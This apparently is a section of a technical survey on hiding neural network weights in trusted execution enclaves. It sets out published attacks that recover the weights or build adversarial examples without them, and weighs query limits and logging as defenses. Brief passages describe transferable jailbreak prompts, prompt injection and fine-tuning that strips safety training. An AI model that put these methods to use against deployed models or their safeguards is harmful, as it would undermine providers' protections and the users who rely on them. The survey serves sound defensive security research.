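*TransLinkGuard* (2024) adapts shuffling to transformers. Each layer has its own secret order for its weights, and works correctly only if its inputs arrive in the matching order. Suppose a layer has the weights 3, 5 and 2 and receives the inputs 7, 1 and 4. The correct result is 21 + 5 + 8 = 34. If the developer has reordered the weights to 5, 2 and 3, the same inputs give 35 + 2 + 12 = 49. The result is 34 again only if the enclave reorders the inputs to 1, 4 and 7.

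TransLinkGuard calls this step authorization, because the model doesn't work properly without it. If the enclave only reordered the values, an attacker could work out the new order by comparing what went in with what came out. Instead, the enclave masks the values near the end of one transformer layer, lets the GPU continue calculating on the masked values, then removes the mask and reorders them for the next layer. An attacker guessing the order would face an enormous number of possibilities, but every weight keeps its original value, so an attacker with a similar public model may not have to guess.

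Other designs combine these techniques. *NNSplitter* changes about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their original values in the enclave, while *LoRO* adds noise to every weight. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes such designs as heuristic combinations of algebraic tricks and calls for a more systematic way to judge what they protect.

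### Disguise by trial and error

*Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the disguise. It adds small layers to the model that ruin its accuracy for unauthorized users, while authorized users still get correct answers. It also measures which layers are most sensitive to this treatment and concentrates on them, which reduces the data passing between the enclave and the GPU.

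Without authorization, Phantom's models were right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, which is no better than guessing. So an attacker can't simply run the exposed model, but this low accuracy doesn't measure how well the weights are hidden. Even a simple shuffle of the weights could make a model useless until someone works out the order.

The tests against attackers who try to repair or copy the model are more informative. Bai and colleagues report that Phantom resisted model stealing and fine-tuning attacks better than earlier designs, with an average success rate of 6.99% for model stealing. However, they found their disguise through a search, which can only account for the attacks its designers included. The result is therefore weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who studies the added layers and tries to remove them.

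### Changing the direction of the weights

*Game of Arrows* (2025) introduced an attack called ArrowMatch, which matches disguised weights to public ones, and a defense against such matching called ArrowCloak. ArrowMatch treats each row or column of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that scaling changes only an arrow's length and shuffling changes only its place in the list. The attacker can therefore match each disguised arrow to the public one that points in the most similar direction.

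ArrowCloak changes the direction too. For each weight vector $w_i$, it calculates

$$\hat{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

and then shuffles the results. The numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret and differ between vectors, while the secret vector $v$ is the same for all of them.

Suppose a private weight vector is (3, 1) and its public counterpart is (2.9, 1.1). Scaling the private vector by 2 gives (6, 2), which still points in almost the same direction as the public one. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is 0.999. Adding $q_i v$, with $v$ = (1, 2) and $q_i$ = -3, gives the disguised vector (6, 2) - (3, 6) = (3, -4), whose similarity to the public vector is only 0.28.

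The enclave can still undo the disguise with little computation. For an input of (7, 2), the correct result is 7 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 23. The GPU uses the disguised vector and returns 7 × 3 - 2 × 4 = 13. The enclave multiplies the input by $v$ to get 11, adds 3 × 11 to the GPU's result to get 46, and divides by 2 to get 23. It needs to multiply the input by $v$ only once, no matter how many weight vectors the layer has.

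ArrowCloak's designers argue that recovering the secret numbers amounts to solving a Learning with Errors problem, which means finding a secret hidden in many slightly inaccurate equations. Cryptographers base encryption on such problems because they appear very hard to solve. But encryption schemes generate their numbers to make the problem hard, whereas ArrowCloak has to use a real model's weights and adds the same vector to all of them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports an attack that uses this shared structure.

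### Disguising the whole calculation

ShadowNet and ArrowCloak have to return to the enclave for every non-linear step. Amulet (Mao et al., 2025) needs the enclave only at the beginning and end of a query. The GPU computes everything in between, including the non-linear steps, on disguised values.

For a linear layer, Amulet multiplies the input and the weights by random matrices:

$$\tilde{X} = P X Q_0, \qquad \tilde{W}_1 = Q_0^{-1} W_1 Q_1, \qquad \tilde{X}\tilde{W}_1 = P\,(X W_1)\,Q_1$$

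$X$ is the input and $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix. $P$, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are secret. $Q_0$ cancels in the multiplication, so the result is the correct output disguised by $P$ and $Q_1$. The next layer's weights begin with $Q_1^{-1}$, so the GPU can continue without any correction from the enclave.

Suppose, with single numbers in place of matrices, that two layers multiply an input of 7 by 3 and then by 4, giving 84. This example leaves out $P$ and uses 2, 5 and 10 as the secret numbers. The enclave sends the GPU 7 × 2 = 14. The first weight is disguised as 3 × 5 ÷ 2 = 7.5 and the second as 4 × 10 ÷ 5 = 8. The GPU calculates 14 × 7.5 × 8 = 840, and the enclave divides by 10 to get 84. With matrices, each disguised weight is a mixture of many original weights instead of a scaled copy of one, which should make matching much harder.

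ReLU needs different treatment because it acts on each value separately, so applying it to a mixture would give wrong results. Before a ReLU step, Amulet converts the mixture into a larger, shuffled table that contains several copies of each real value, each multiplied by a different positive number. If the real values are -2 and 3 and the multipliers are 0.3 and 0.7, the table contains -0.6, -1.4, 0.9 and 2.1. ReLU turns the first two into zero and leaves the others unchanged, just as it would with -2 and 3. Amulet then converts the table back into a mixture. With GELU, a smoother alternative that many transformers use, scaling the input doesn't scale the output by the same factor, so one of the multipliers has to be exactly 1 to include the real value in the table.

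An attacker who chooses the model's inputs might try to work out the disguise by comparing them with what leaves the enclave. To prevent this, Amulet also applies a new one-time mask to the input of every query.

Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on 12 models, from small image classifiers to the largest version of GPT-2. The disguised models always predicted the same class as the originals, because the changes cancel out except for small rounding errors. Amulet therefore avoids the loss of accuracy that TEESlice can cause.

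The paper's security case rests mainly on proofs that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. The paper also shows that the disguised weights are distributed very differently from the originals, but that doesn't prevent someone from undoing the disguise. The main text reports no attempt to recover the weights.

The proofs also seem overstated. According to one, the GPU gets no information about the values entering a non-linear step. But in the ReLU example, every copy has the same sign as the real value, so the GPU still gets a very small amount of information, because counting the positive and negative copies reveals what share of the real values are positive.

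Transformers raise a more serious concern. They calculate attention scores, which determine how much each word draws on the others, by multiplying two sets of values called queries and keys. Amulet disguises both sets, but according to Mao and colleagues' equations, the disguises cancel when the GPU multiplies them, leaving the real attention scores in a shuffled order. These scores depend on the private weights, and an attacker who chose the text might be able to work out the order. Transformer layers must also share one of the secret matrices, because each layer adds its output to its input. The proofs treat each layer separately and assume that combining layers reveals nothing more, but an attacker could compare layers that share a matrix.

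## The case that concealment does not make a model robust

The designs in the previous sections all try to stop an attacker from computing useful gradients. Skeptics object that this makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove any of them. An enclave doesn't change the function a model computes, so an altered image that fools the model outside the enclave also fools it inside.

Suppose a model takes two numbers and answers "stop sign" whenever $3x_1 - 2x_2$ is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.6), the result is 0.3, and the answer is correct. An attacker who can change each number by 0.1 and knows the weights, 3 and -2, can tell to lower the first number and raise the second, which gives -0.2 and a wrong answer. If an enclave hides the weights, the model still misclassifies (0.4, 0.7), but the attacker has to find that input by trial. There are only four ways to move two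 numbers up or down, so four queries are enough. An image with 150,528 numbers has far too many combinations to try one by one, so the dispute is about how efficiently an attacker can search without the weights.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues argued early on, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), that even if a defender keeps secret the directions in which a model is sensitive, attackers can discover them by other means. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) warns that a defense can score well in tests because the attack program failed to find adversarial examples that still exist, and that researchers can't easily tell this apart from a real improvement in the model.

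### Defenses that only hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The defenses' developers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attackers, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that a defense makes missing, random, or too large or small to use. Some did this by first cleaning up the image with a step that has no usable derivative.

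The researchers broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, within the limits that each defense's designers had set. Four of the models had 0% accuracy under attack, two had 5% and 9%, and one had 55%.

One of their main tools was BPDA, which replaces the blocked step with a stand-in when calculating gradients. In the notation used for Pelta, the attacker computes

$$\nabla_x L \approx \hat{J}^{T}\delta$$

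Here $\hat{J}$ contains the derivatives of the stand-in, while the adjoint $\delta$ still comes from the real model. If the blocked step only cleans up the image, its output is nearly the same as its input, so the attacker can treat it as doing nothing and use $\delta$ directly. Each attack step is then slightly wrong, and the attacker usually needs more of them, but the errors tend not to matter over many steps.

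These results show that a rough gradient is often enough, so an enclave has to prevent the attacker from approximating the hidden layers, which is harder than preventing them from reading the exact weights. The results don't show directly that an enclave would fail, because Athalye and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole defense, including the step that blocks the gradient. A stand-in for a known step is much easier to write than one for secret layers.

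Athalye and colleagues found that their attack became many times less effective or failed entirely when they also ran the image through the stand-in instead of the real step. This favors an attacker who owns the phone and can have the enclave run the real hidden layers on any image. An attacker without the device might have only the stand-in.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defense has only hidden the gradient, such as black-box attacks working better than white-box attacks. This should be impossible, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Papernot and colleagues had found a case of this in a classifier of handwritten digits. They had used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. A single-step gradient attack on the model itself fooled it 10% of the time,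 but examples built on a surrogate fooled it 39% of the time. The training examples changed pixels by 0.15, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), while the attacks changed them by 0.3. When the training examples also changed pixels by 0.3, both attacks succeeded only about 1% of the time.

Partial shielding will probably show the same sign, because it weakens gradient attacks but not black-box attacks. Pelta's high robust accuracies therefore apply only to attackers who rely on gradients.

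### Building examples on a surrogate

An attacker who can't approximate the hidden layers can replace the whole model with a surrogate. Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that this works with label-only access and almost no training data:

1. The attacker collects a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and asks the protected model to label them.
2. They train a surrogate on these labels. Its architecture doesn't have to match the protected model's.
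3. They use the surrogate's gradients to shift each input in a direction in which its answer changes quickly, which produces new inputs that say more about where the boundaries between labels lie.
4. They ask the protected model to label the new inputs as well, and return to step 2.

The researchers tried this on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained models for its customers. Starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, they trained a surrogate that classified only 67% of test digits correctly. MetaMind's model still misclassified 79% of the adversarial examples they built using the surrogate. With 150 digits from a standard test set, the surrogate's accuracy rose to 81% and the transfer rate to 84%. On similar services run by Amazon and Google, 800 queries were enough to reach transfer rates of 96% and 89%.

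However, digits are an easy target. The attacks could change each pixel by 0.3, about ten times the limit in Pelta's CIFAR tests, which is easy to see even if the digit remains readable. The researchers had also trained the target models themselves, using the companies' automated tools, so they weren't attacking products the companies had built with security in mind.

A surrogate with low accuracy may still be useful to an attacker. In a test on traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from surrogates with 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly related. For most of the shielding designs above, the reported measure is the accuracy of a stolen copy, because the designs are meant to prevent theft. A copy too inaccurate to be useful to a competitor may still be good enough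 for building adversarial examples, so low accuracy doesn't show that an enclave prevents these attacks.

The surrogate doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler method, could both serve as surrogates for every type of classifier the study covered except decision trees.

Transfer attacks take little effort but are unreliable. *Guessing Smart* (2018) points out that if a defender reduces transferability, an attacker may have no success even after thousands of attempts. An attacker with only a surrogate also can't tell whether an example will work until they try it on the protected model. Attackers with query access can avoid this problem by searching for examples on the protected model itself.

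### Searching with confidence scores

As explained earlier, estimating the full gradient of VGG-16 from its confidence scores would take 150,529 queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that doesn't estimate a gradient at all. The attacker first covers the image with faint vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. They then pick a square at random, shift each color within it up or down by the full amount allowed, and query the model. If the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer has shrunk, they keep the change. Otherwise, they discard it and try another square. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

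Squares work well because a compact patch fully covers more of a convolutional network's small grids of weights than the same number of scattered pixels would. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changes at random, the attack needed an average of 339 queries on ResNet-50, compared with 73 for squares.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photos, with changes of up to 0.05 per color value and at most 10,000 queries per photo. The attack fooled ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on practically every photo and failed on 0.3% of photos with Inception v3, another standard classifier. On VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the photos.

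The Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, can outperform gradient-based attacks when a model's gradients are misleading. On one digit classifier, a PGD attack with 100 starting points reduced accuracy to 36%, while a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

More recent work has reduced the number of queries only slightly, perhaps because it was already so low. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, train a small network during the attack to predict how a change will affect the scores. The attacker can then do most of the computation on their own computer between queries. Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average number of queries from 147 to 107. Against ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet, the median fell from 102 to 79, but the average rose from 204 to 311 because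 difficult photos took more queries.

Krone and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained model. Their black-box attack fooled it on 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD with full access to the weights. Hiding this model's weights would therefore have made little difference to whether an attack succeeded, although successful black-box attacks needed an average of 1,117 queries. The sample is small, but the result fits the skeptics' view that robustness comes from how a developer trains a model. However, Queyrut and colleagues cite studies in which adversarial training made models less accurate on ordinary images.

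### Searching with labels alone

A model that runs entirely in an enclave and returns only labels is harder to attack, because most small changes don't affect the label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes a search that stays close to the boundary, where small changes do. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as the original photo mixed with random noise:

1. The attacker moves the image back toward the original photo until the label is about to become correct. They find this point by repeatedly halving the distance.
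2. They make a hundred or more tiny random changes at that point and note which ones leave the label wrong. Averaging these results gives an approximate direction away from the correct answer.
3. They take a step in that direction and return to step 1, which usually brings them closer to the original photo than before.

On ResNet-50, the search found an adversarial version of half the test photos within 1,000 queries while changing no color value by more than 0.057. The median change fell to 0.017 after 5,000 queries and 0.007 after 20,000. The paper estimates that 10,000 to 15,000 queries are enough to match a white-box attack on ImageNet. That comparison favors the label-only attack, which could produce any wrong answer, while the white-box attack had to produce a particular one. When the label-only attack also had to produce a particular wrong answer, it couldn't match the white-box attack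 within 25,000 queries.

Later attacks have narrowed this gap. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that predicts where its search is heading from earlier steps and estimates the gradient there. In tests on Swin Transformer, a more recent image classifier, each method had 20,000 queries to produce a particular wrong answer. The average overall size of the changes needed was more than three times as large for HopSkipJumpAttack as for the new attack.

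Surrogates can help here too. The attacker uses the surrogate to find a promising direction and then checks it on the protected model, so a bad direction wastes only a few queries. Xu and colleagues tried this on a classifier based on CLIP, a model that links images with text. They counted an attack as successful if the root-mean-square change per color value was below about 0.032, or 8 of the 255 steps. With 10,000 queries, they succeeded on 30.7% of photos without a surrogate and on 78.8% with two public image classifiers as surrogates. With the same surrogates and only 2,000 queries, they succeeded on 48.7%.

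The table shows what an attacker without gradients has to pay. A white-box attacker needs no queries at all.

| What the attacker gets | Protected model | Size of change | Success | Queries | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | ResNet-50 | up to 0.05 | 100% | 73 per image on average | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Confidence scores | ViT-B/16 | up to 0.05 | 99.9% | 204 per image on average | Krone and colleagues |
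| Labels | ResNet-50 | up to 0.057 | 50% | 1,000 per image | *HopSkipJumpAttack* |
| Labels | CLIP | 0.032 (root mean square) | 30.7% | 10,000 per image | Xu and colleagues |
| Labels and two surrogates | CLIP | 0.032 (root mean square) | 78.8% | 10,000 per image | Xu and colleagues |
| Labels, used to train a surrogate | Amazon digit classifier | up to 0.3 | 96.2% | 800 in total | Papernot and colleagues |

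The rows come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. But on ResNet-50, losing the confidence scores seems to hinder the attacker far more than losing the gradients. Any design that leaves the last layers outside the enclave, as Pelta does, exposes those scores.

### What changes with language models

An attacker can't alter a word by a tiny amount, but can still use gradients to search for harmful prompts. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a method that uses gradients to predict which wording changes will make a language model more likely to answer a request it should refuse. The method requires the model's weights, so an enclave prevents an attacker from running it on the protected model. The attacker can still run it on an openly available model and try the resulting prompts on the protected one. Zou and colleagues reported that some of their prompts also worked on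 closed commercial models.

The success rates for images don't apply to language models. Prompts have no equivalent to the limit of 0.05 per color value, because the attacker can often write whatever they like. Someone also has to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a success.

A language model also gives its users more information than an image classifier that returns only a label. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of language models offered as services in *From Models to Services*. They note that a user may see the text, how long it took to produce, and sometimes the probabilities of the most likely words. These probabilities are equivalent to confidence scores, so a provider that withholds them gives the attacker less information to guide the search.

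Some attacks work without access to the model's weights or output probabilities. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an inherent weakness of the interface, because the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. An enclave doesn't prevent the attack, because it passes that text to the model unchanged.

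An attacker may be able to change hidden weights without reading them. Many providers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples, and Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that use this service to remove a model's safety training. An enclave does not prevent these attacks, because the provider changes the weights at the attacker's request.

### Rebuilding a model from its answers

Training a surrogate to imitate a protected model's answers to many prompts is a form of model stealing, usually called distillation when applied to language models. Encryption can't prevent this, because the provider sells those answers. Zhou and colleagues also cite research in which attackers recovered proprietary weights through an ordinary interface, which would give them some of what an enclave is supposed to hide.

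The protection a query limit gives depends on why the attacker wants a copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that stealing a model through its answers takes tens of thousands of queries. A competitor needs that many because the copy has to perform well. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 on handwritten digits, because they only wanted useful gradients. A harder task would take more, and the number for a large language model could be very different. Still, a limit just low enough to prevent theft may allow plenty of queries for an attacker who only wants to fool the model.

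Someone attacking a language model can start with an open model and may not have to distill anything at first. They can then use the protected model's answers to make the open model more similar to it, as attackers do with a public base model under partial shielding.

### Limiting, logging and refusing queries

Defenders of concealment reply that black-box attacks depend on getting answers from the model, and the provider can set conditions on those answers. A hosted service checks who its users are, limits their query rate, and charges for queries. It can also log queries and refuse suspicious ones. None of this is possible once an attacker has the weights, because nobody else can see or count the gradients they compute on their own machine. Defenders conclude that concealment is worthwhile even if it removes no adversarial examples, because query limits would be pointless without it.

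*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) estimates that practical query limits are often between a few hundred and a few thousand. If a service allowed 1,000 queries per user and returned confidence scores, an attacker using the Square Attack could expect to fool ViT-B/16 on about five photos. If it returned only labels, they would have roughly an even chance of fooling ResNet-50 on one photo. Such a limit would therefore seriously hinder label-only searches, which have to start again for each image. It would be less effective against surrogate models, because an attacker who has trained one can build any number of adversarial examples without further queries.

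A query log could reveal an attack even below the limit, because Square Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack send hundreds of near copies of the same photo, which few ordinary users would do. But Papernot and colleagues point out that several users can share the queries. With 100 accounts, a search that takes 10,000 queries needs only 100 from each. The service would have to compare queries across accounts to detect this, or make accounts too expensive to open by the hundred.

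The service also has to count images rather than requests. Krone and colleagues found that an attacker who can send 64 images in one request needs only 13 requests instead of 107. Those 13 requests contain about 830 images, so a limit on images would catch an attack that a limit on requests would mostly miss.

It is less clear how often these controls stop real attackers. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers tested attacks on deployed services more than twice as often as defenses.

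An enclave on the attacker's own phone has none of these controls by default. If it takes a tenth of a second to classify an image, it can answer 10,000 queries in about 17 minutes without anyone else knowing. Even at the 7.2 seconds per frame that Serdab's slowest model took inside an SGX enclave, the same queries would take only 20 hours. A developer can therefore learn little about what a patient phone owner could achieve from the limits of 10,000 or 25,000 queries in the label-only studies.

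A developer could build a query counter into the enclave, as Schlögl and Böhme suggest for metering. But the counter would have to keep its count through a restart, and the limit would have to be high enough for ordinary use. Someone sorting a large photo library may legitimately classify thousands of images in an afternoon, and that many queries would be enough for a label-only attack on several images. An attacker who reached the limit could also buy a second phone and continue there.

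A rented server is easier to control, even though the cloud operator owns the machine. The developer can write the enclave's program so that it answers only queries signed by the developer's gateway. The operator would then have to submit queries through that gateway like any other customer, and the developer could count them.

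## Do the exposed layers give the hidden ones away?

Partial shielding works only if an attacker can learn little about the layers inside the enclave from the ones outside. The main evidence on this question is a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which measured how much of the protected model an attacker could rebuild when given a public base model. The attackers in DarkneTZ's and Magnitude's own tests had no such model.

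### Filling the gaps from a public model

Zhang and colleagues compared their own design, TEESlice, with the four rules for choosing layers and with ShadowNet, which disguises the weights of every convolution. DarkneTZ hid the last layer, Serdab the first four, Magnitude the largest 1% of weights and SOTER a random 20% of the layers. The tests used the four sets of images described earlier and five image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19), each of which had started from a public model.

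The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker works out the model's architecture from its exposed part and its answers, and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
2. They copy the exposed weights into the public model. Wherever the enclave hides a weight, the public one stays in place.
3. They send the protected model a number of images equal to less than 1% of its training set, record the labels it returns, and train the combined model on them.

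CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so the attacker gets fewer than 500 labels. For CIFAR-100, that is about five per category.

If the enclave conceals the whole model, the attacker still has the public model and the labels but can't copy any of the protected weights. This case is the baseline for the results below. A ratio of 4 means the stolen copy was four times as accurate as one stolen from a fully concealed model.

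### How good the stolen copies were

The 2023 benchmark reports average ratios for AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16. The extended *TEESlice* paper gives averages for all five classifiers.

| Design | Stealing, three classifiers | Stealing, five classifiers | Membership inference, three classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 4.28 | 4.57 | 1.39 |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 4.27 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 4.10 | 1.34 |
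| Magnitude | 3.91 | 3.85 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 4.20 | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 4.56 | 1.39 |
| TEESlice | 1.23 | 1.32 | 1.00 |

(The introduction to the 2023 paper gives slightly different ratios for the unshielded model, 4.24 and 1.36.)

The five older designs barely hindered model theft. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a copy of the unshielded model reached 95.9% accuracy. The stolen copy reached 87.6% against DarkneTZ, 89.9% against Magnitude, 92.6% against SOTER and 93.9% against Serdab. It reached only 31.4% against TEESlice and 19.9% against full concealment, compared with 10% for random guessing.

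The ratios depend heavily on the baseline. UTKFace has only four categories, and copies stolen from fully concealed models scored 45% to 49%, so even a perfect copy could barely exceed a ratio of 2. ShadowNet's ratio of 4.28 seems to be a mistake, because the 12 individual results in the same table average 3.98. At 3.98, ShadowNet would still be level with the other older designs.

The small gap between TEESlice and full concealment may be mostly noise. In four of the 12 cases, the copy stolen from TEESlice was less accurate than the one stolen from a fully concealed model, although an attacker facing TEESlice has at least as much information. In the worst case for TEESlice, VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy was 30.9% accurate, compared with 14.6% under full concealment.

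Zhang and colleagues also tested TEESlice on BART, a language model, using three text classification tasks. Stolen copies averaged 55.5%, compared with 56.1% under full concealment and 81.5% with no shield. The researchers did not test the older designs on language models.

### How much the enclave would have to hide

The simplest remedy is to hide more of the model. Zhang and colleagues did this under each of the four rules until the stolen copy was no better than one made with the whole model hidden. On average, the enclave then had to do 82% of the computation when it hid layers from the output end, 91% when it hid the largest weights, and 95% when it hid layers from the input end or at random. With TEESlice, the enclave had to do 4.95% of the computation.

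The amount also varied unpredictably. On AlexNet, hiding layers from the output end took 39% of the computation for STL10 and UTKFace but 100% for both CIFAR datasets. A developer would have to attack each new model to find the right setting.

These shares may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tried only a few settings for each rule. For the largest weights and the random layers, they tested nothing between hiding 90% and hiding everything. The rules are also crude. Sun and colleagues attacked each model to choose what TensorShield hides, and they needed to hide far less.

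DarkneTZ's rule of hiding layers from the output end did better at its original purpose, stopping membership inference. The layers it had to hide accounted for 16.5% of the computation on average, the least of the four rules but still more than the single layer DarkneTZ recommended.

### Adversarial examples built on the stolen copies

Zhang and colleagues also used each stolen copy as a surrogate for building adversarial examples, which is the result closest to the question of white-box attacks. They ran seven steps of PGD with changes of up to 0.03 and measured the transfer rate. These are the results for all 20 combinations of classifier and image set:

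| Design | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DarkneTZ | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 6.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| SOTER | 58.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ShadowNet | 64.1% | 100% | 100% |
| TEESlice | 1.5% | 9.8% | 26.7% |
| Full concealment | 4.2% | 11.6% | 27.5% |

Serdab is left out because its published transfer rates can't be right. All 20 are identical to another table's figures for how often the stolen copy gave the same answer as the original.

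Magnitude has two extreme outliers, both on ResNet34, with transfer rates of 6.3% on CIFAR-10 and 8.9% on UTKFace. These stolen copies were about as inaccurate as those from fully concealed models, so the attack seems to have failed to rebuild the model. On the other two image sets, ResNet34's transfer rate was above 98%. The lowest results for SOTER and ShadowNet both come from AlexNet on STL10. A developer could not use the benchmark to predict which models will resist the attack.

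The benchmark supports Papernot and colleagues' finding that an inaccurate surrogate can still be useful to an attacker. When SOTER protected AlexNet on UTKFace, the stolen copy was only 58.9% accurate, about ten percentage points better than under full concealment. But 92.7% of the adversarial examples built on it transferred to the original model, compared with 9.3% under full concealment. The copy contained most of the original's weights, which probably explains the difference.

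The low rates for TEESlice and full concealment apply only to this attack, with one surrogate and very few queries. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a surrogate with the original model's architecture, the transfer rate against TEESlice rose from 14.9% to 39.2% for VGG16 on STL10. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to know that architecture, but an attacker could try several common ones, or use the label-only searches described above, which don't need a surrogate.

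### Undoing ShadowNet's disguise

ShadowNet adds a random kernel to each private one and relies on the attacker not knowing which exposed kernels are random. But it uses too few random kernels. A layer with 64 private kernels and 12 random ones has to use each random one about five times.

Suppose the private kernels are (3, 1) and (1, 4), and the random ones are (60, -45) and (-30, 80). The disguised kernels are then (63, -44) and (-29, 84). The attacker sees all four exposed kernels in a shuffled order and proceeds as follows:

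1. They subtract the kernels from each other in pairs. Most differences are large, such as (63, -44) - (-30, 80) = (93, -124). But (63, -44) - (60, -45) = (3, 1), which is a private kernel without its disguise.
2. They keep only the differences with small values, because real weights vary much less than the random numbers do. Some of these are differences between two private kernels that share a random one, and the attacker discards them.
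3. They compare each recovered kernel with those in the same layer of the public model. If the closest match to (3, 1) is the public model's first kernel, (2.9, 1.1), then (3, 1) goes first.
4. They train the rebuilt model on the labels from their queries to correct the remaining errors.

Zhang and colleagues put more than 95% of the kernels back in the right place this way.

Their description leaves out the secret scalar that ShadowNet also applies to each private kernel. The scalar probably wouldn't have helped much, because subtracting the random kernel would leave a scaled copy of the private one, which still points in the same direction as its public counterpart.

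The paper that introduced GroupCover, another shielding design, also presented an attack on such disguises. According to Mao and colleagues, the attack reverses the disguise by grouping similar kernels.

### Attacks on disguised language models

ArrowMatch, the 2025 attack introduced earlier, matches disguised weight vectors to public ones by direction. ArrowCloak hides each vector's direction by adding a multiple of one secret vector, $v$, to it.

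About a year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reported breaking ArrowCloak through what it calls low-rank structure. Everything ArrowCloak adds to a layer's weight vectors lies along a single line, however many vectors the layer has.

A simplified example, not the paper's full method, shows why this is a weakness. Suppose two private weight vectors are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 4, 1), and $v$ is (0, 0, 1). ArrowCloak might double the first and add 10 times $v$, giving (6, 2, 14), and subtract 20 times $v$ from the second, giving (1, 4, -19). The third number now varies far more than the other two, which suggests that $v$ points in that direction. An attacker who ignores the third number is left with (6, 2) and (1, 4). These point in the same directions as the private vectors' first two numbers, (3, 1) and (1, 4), so matching against the public model works again. In a real layer, $v$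 would be a mixture of all the coordinates, but standard statistical methods can find the direction in which a large set of vectors varies most.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) argues that attacks of this kind have been too specific. ArrowMatch deals only with shuffling and scaling. LoRO's designers also attacked disguises that change a small share of the weights, but with hand-tailored methods. The 2026 paper expresses the common techniques in one algebraic form and derives an attack on all of them. It then proposes two more techniques to block it.

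### Masks built from a fixed set

TransLinkGuard relies on one-time masks to protect the secret order of its weights. Because fresh masks take a lot of computation to prepare, some designs create a small set at startup and combine them using new random multipliers for each query. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) presents an attack on this shortcut.

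Suppose the enclave sends the GPU three numbers at a time and stores two masks, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For one query, it multiplies the first mask by 30 and the second by 11, then adds the results to get a new mask, (30, 11, 41). If the real values are (7, 2, 5), the enclave adds the new mask to them and sends the GPU (37, 13, 46).

The third number of the mask equals the sum of the first two, whatever multipliers the enclave picks. The attacker can therefore cancel the mask by subtracting the first two numbers they receive from the third. This gives 46 - 37 - 13 = -4, the same result as for the real values, 5 - 7 - 2 = -4.

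The attacker can discover this relationship by submitting the same input several times. The real values stay the same, so any differences between the outputs come from the masks. After enough repetitions, the attacker knows every pattern that the stored masks can produce. If a layer sends 4,000 numbers and the enclave has 10 stored masks, the masks can hide only 10 independent combinations of those numbers, which leaves the other 3,990 exposed.

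*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* uses this to recover the secret order of the weights in designs such as TransLinkGuard, and reports that the attack scales to current language models. SOTER may have a related problem, because the tests it uses to detect tampering are random combinations of a stored set. A machine's owner who learned the pattern might be able to recognize the tests and answer only those correctly.

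The attack doesn't apply to TEESlice as long as it never reuses a mask. Reviewers of the 2023 paper worried that a heavily used device would run out of masks. Zhang and colleagues replied that the device could request a new batch from the provider when fewer than 5% remained. A developer who wanted the model to work offline would have to let the enclave calculate new masks itself, and might then be tempted to take the shortcut.

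### Which designs have faced an outside attack

Outside researchers have attacked ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and all four rules for choosing layers, and they report serious weaknesses in each. The security evidence for TEESlice, TensorShield, Amulet, Phantom and Pelta comes from their own designers. Mao and colleagues tested TEESlice's accuracy but not its resistance to theft.

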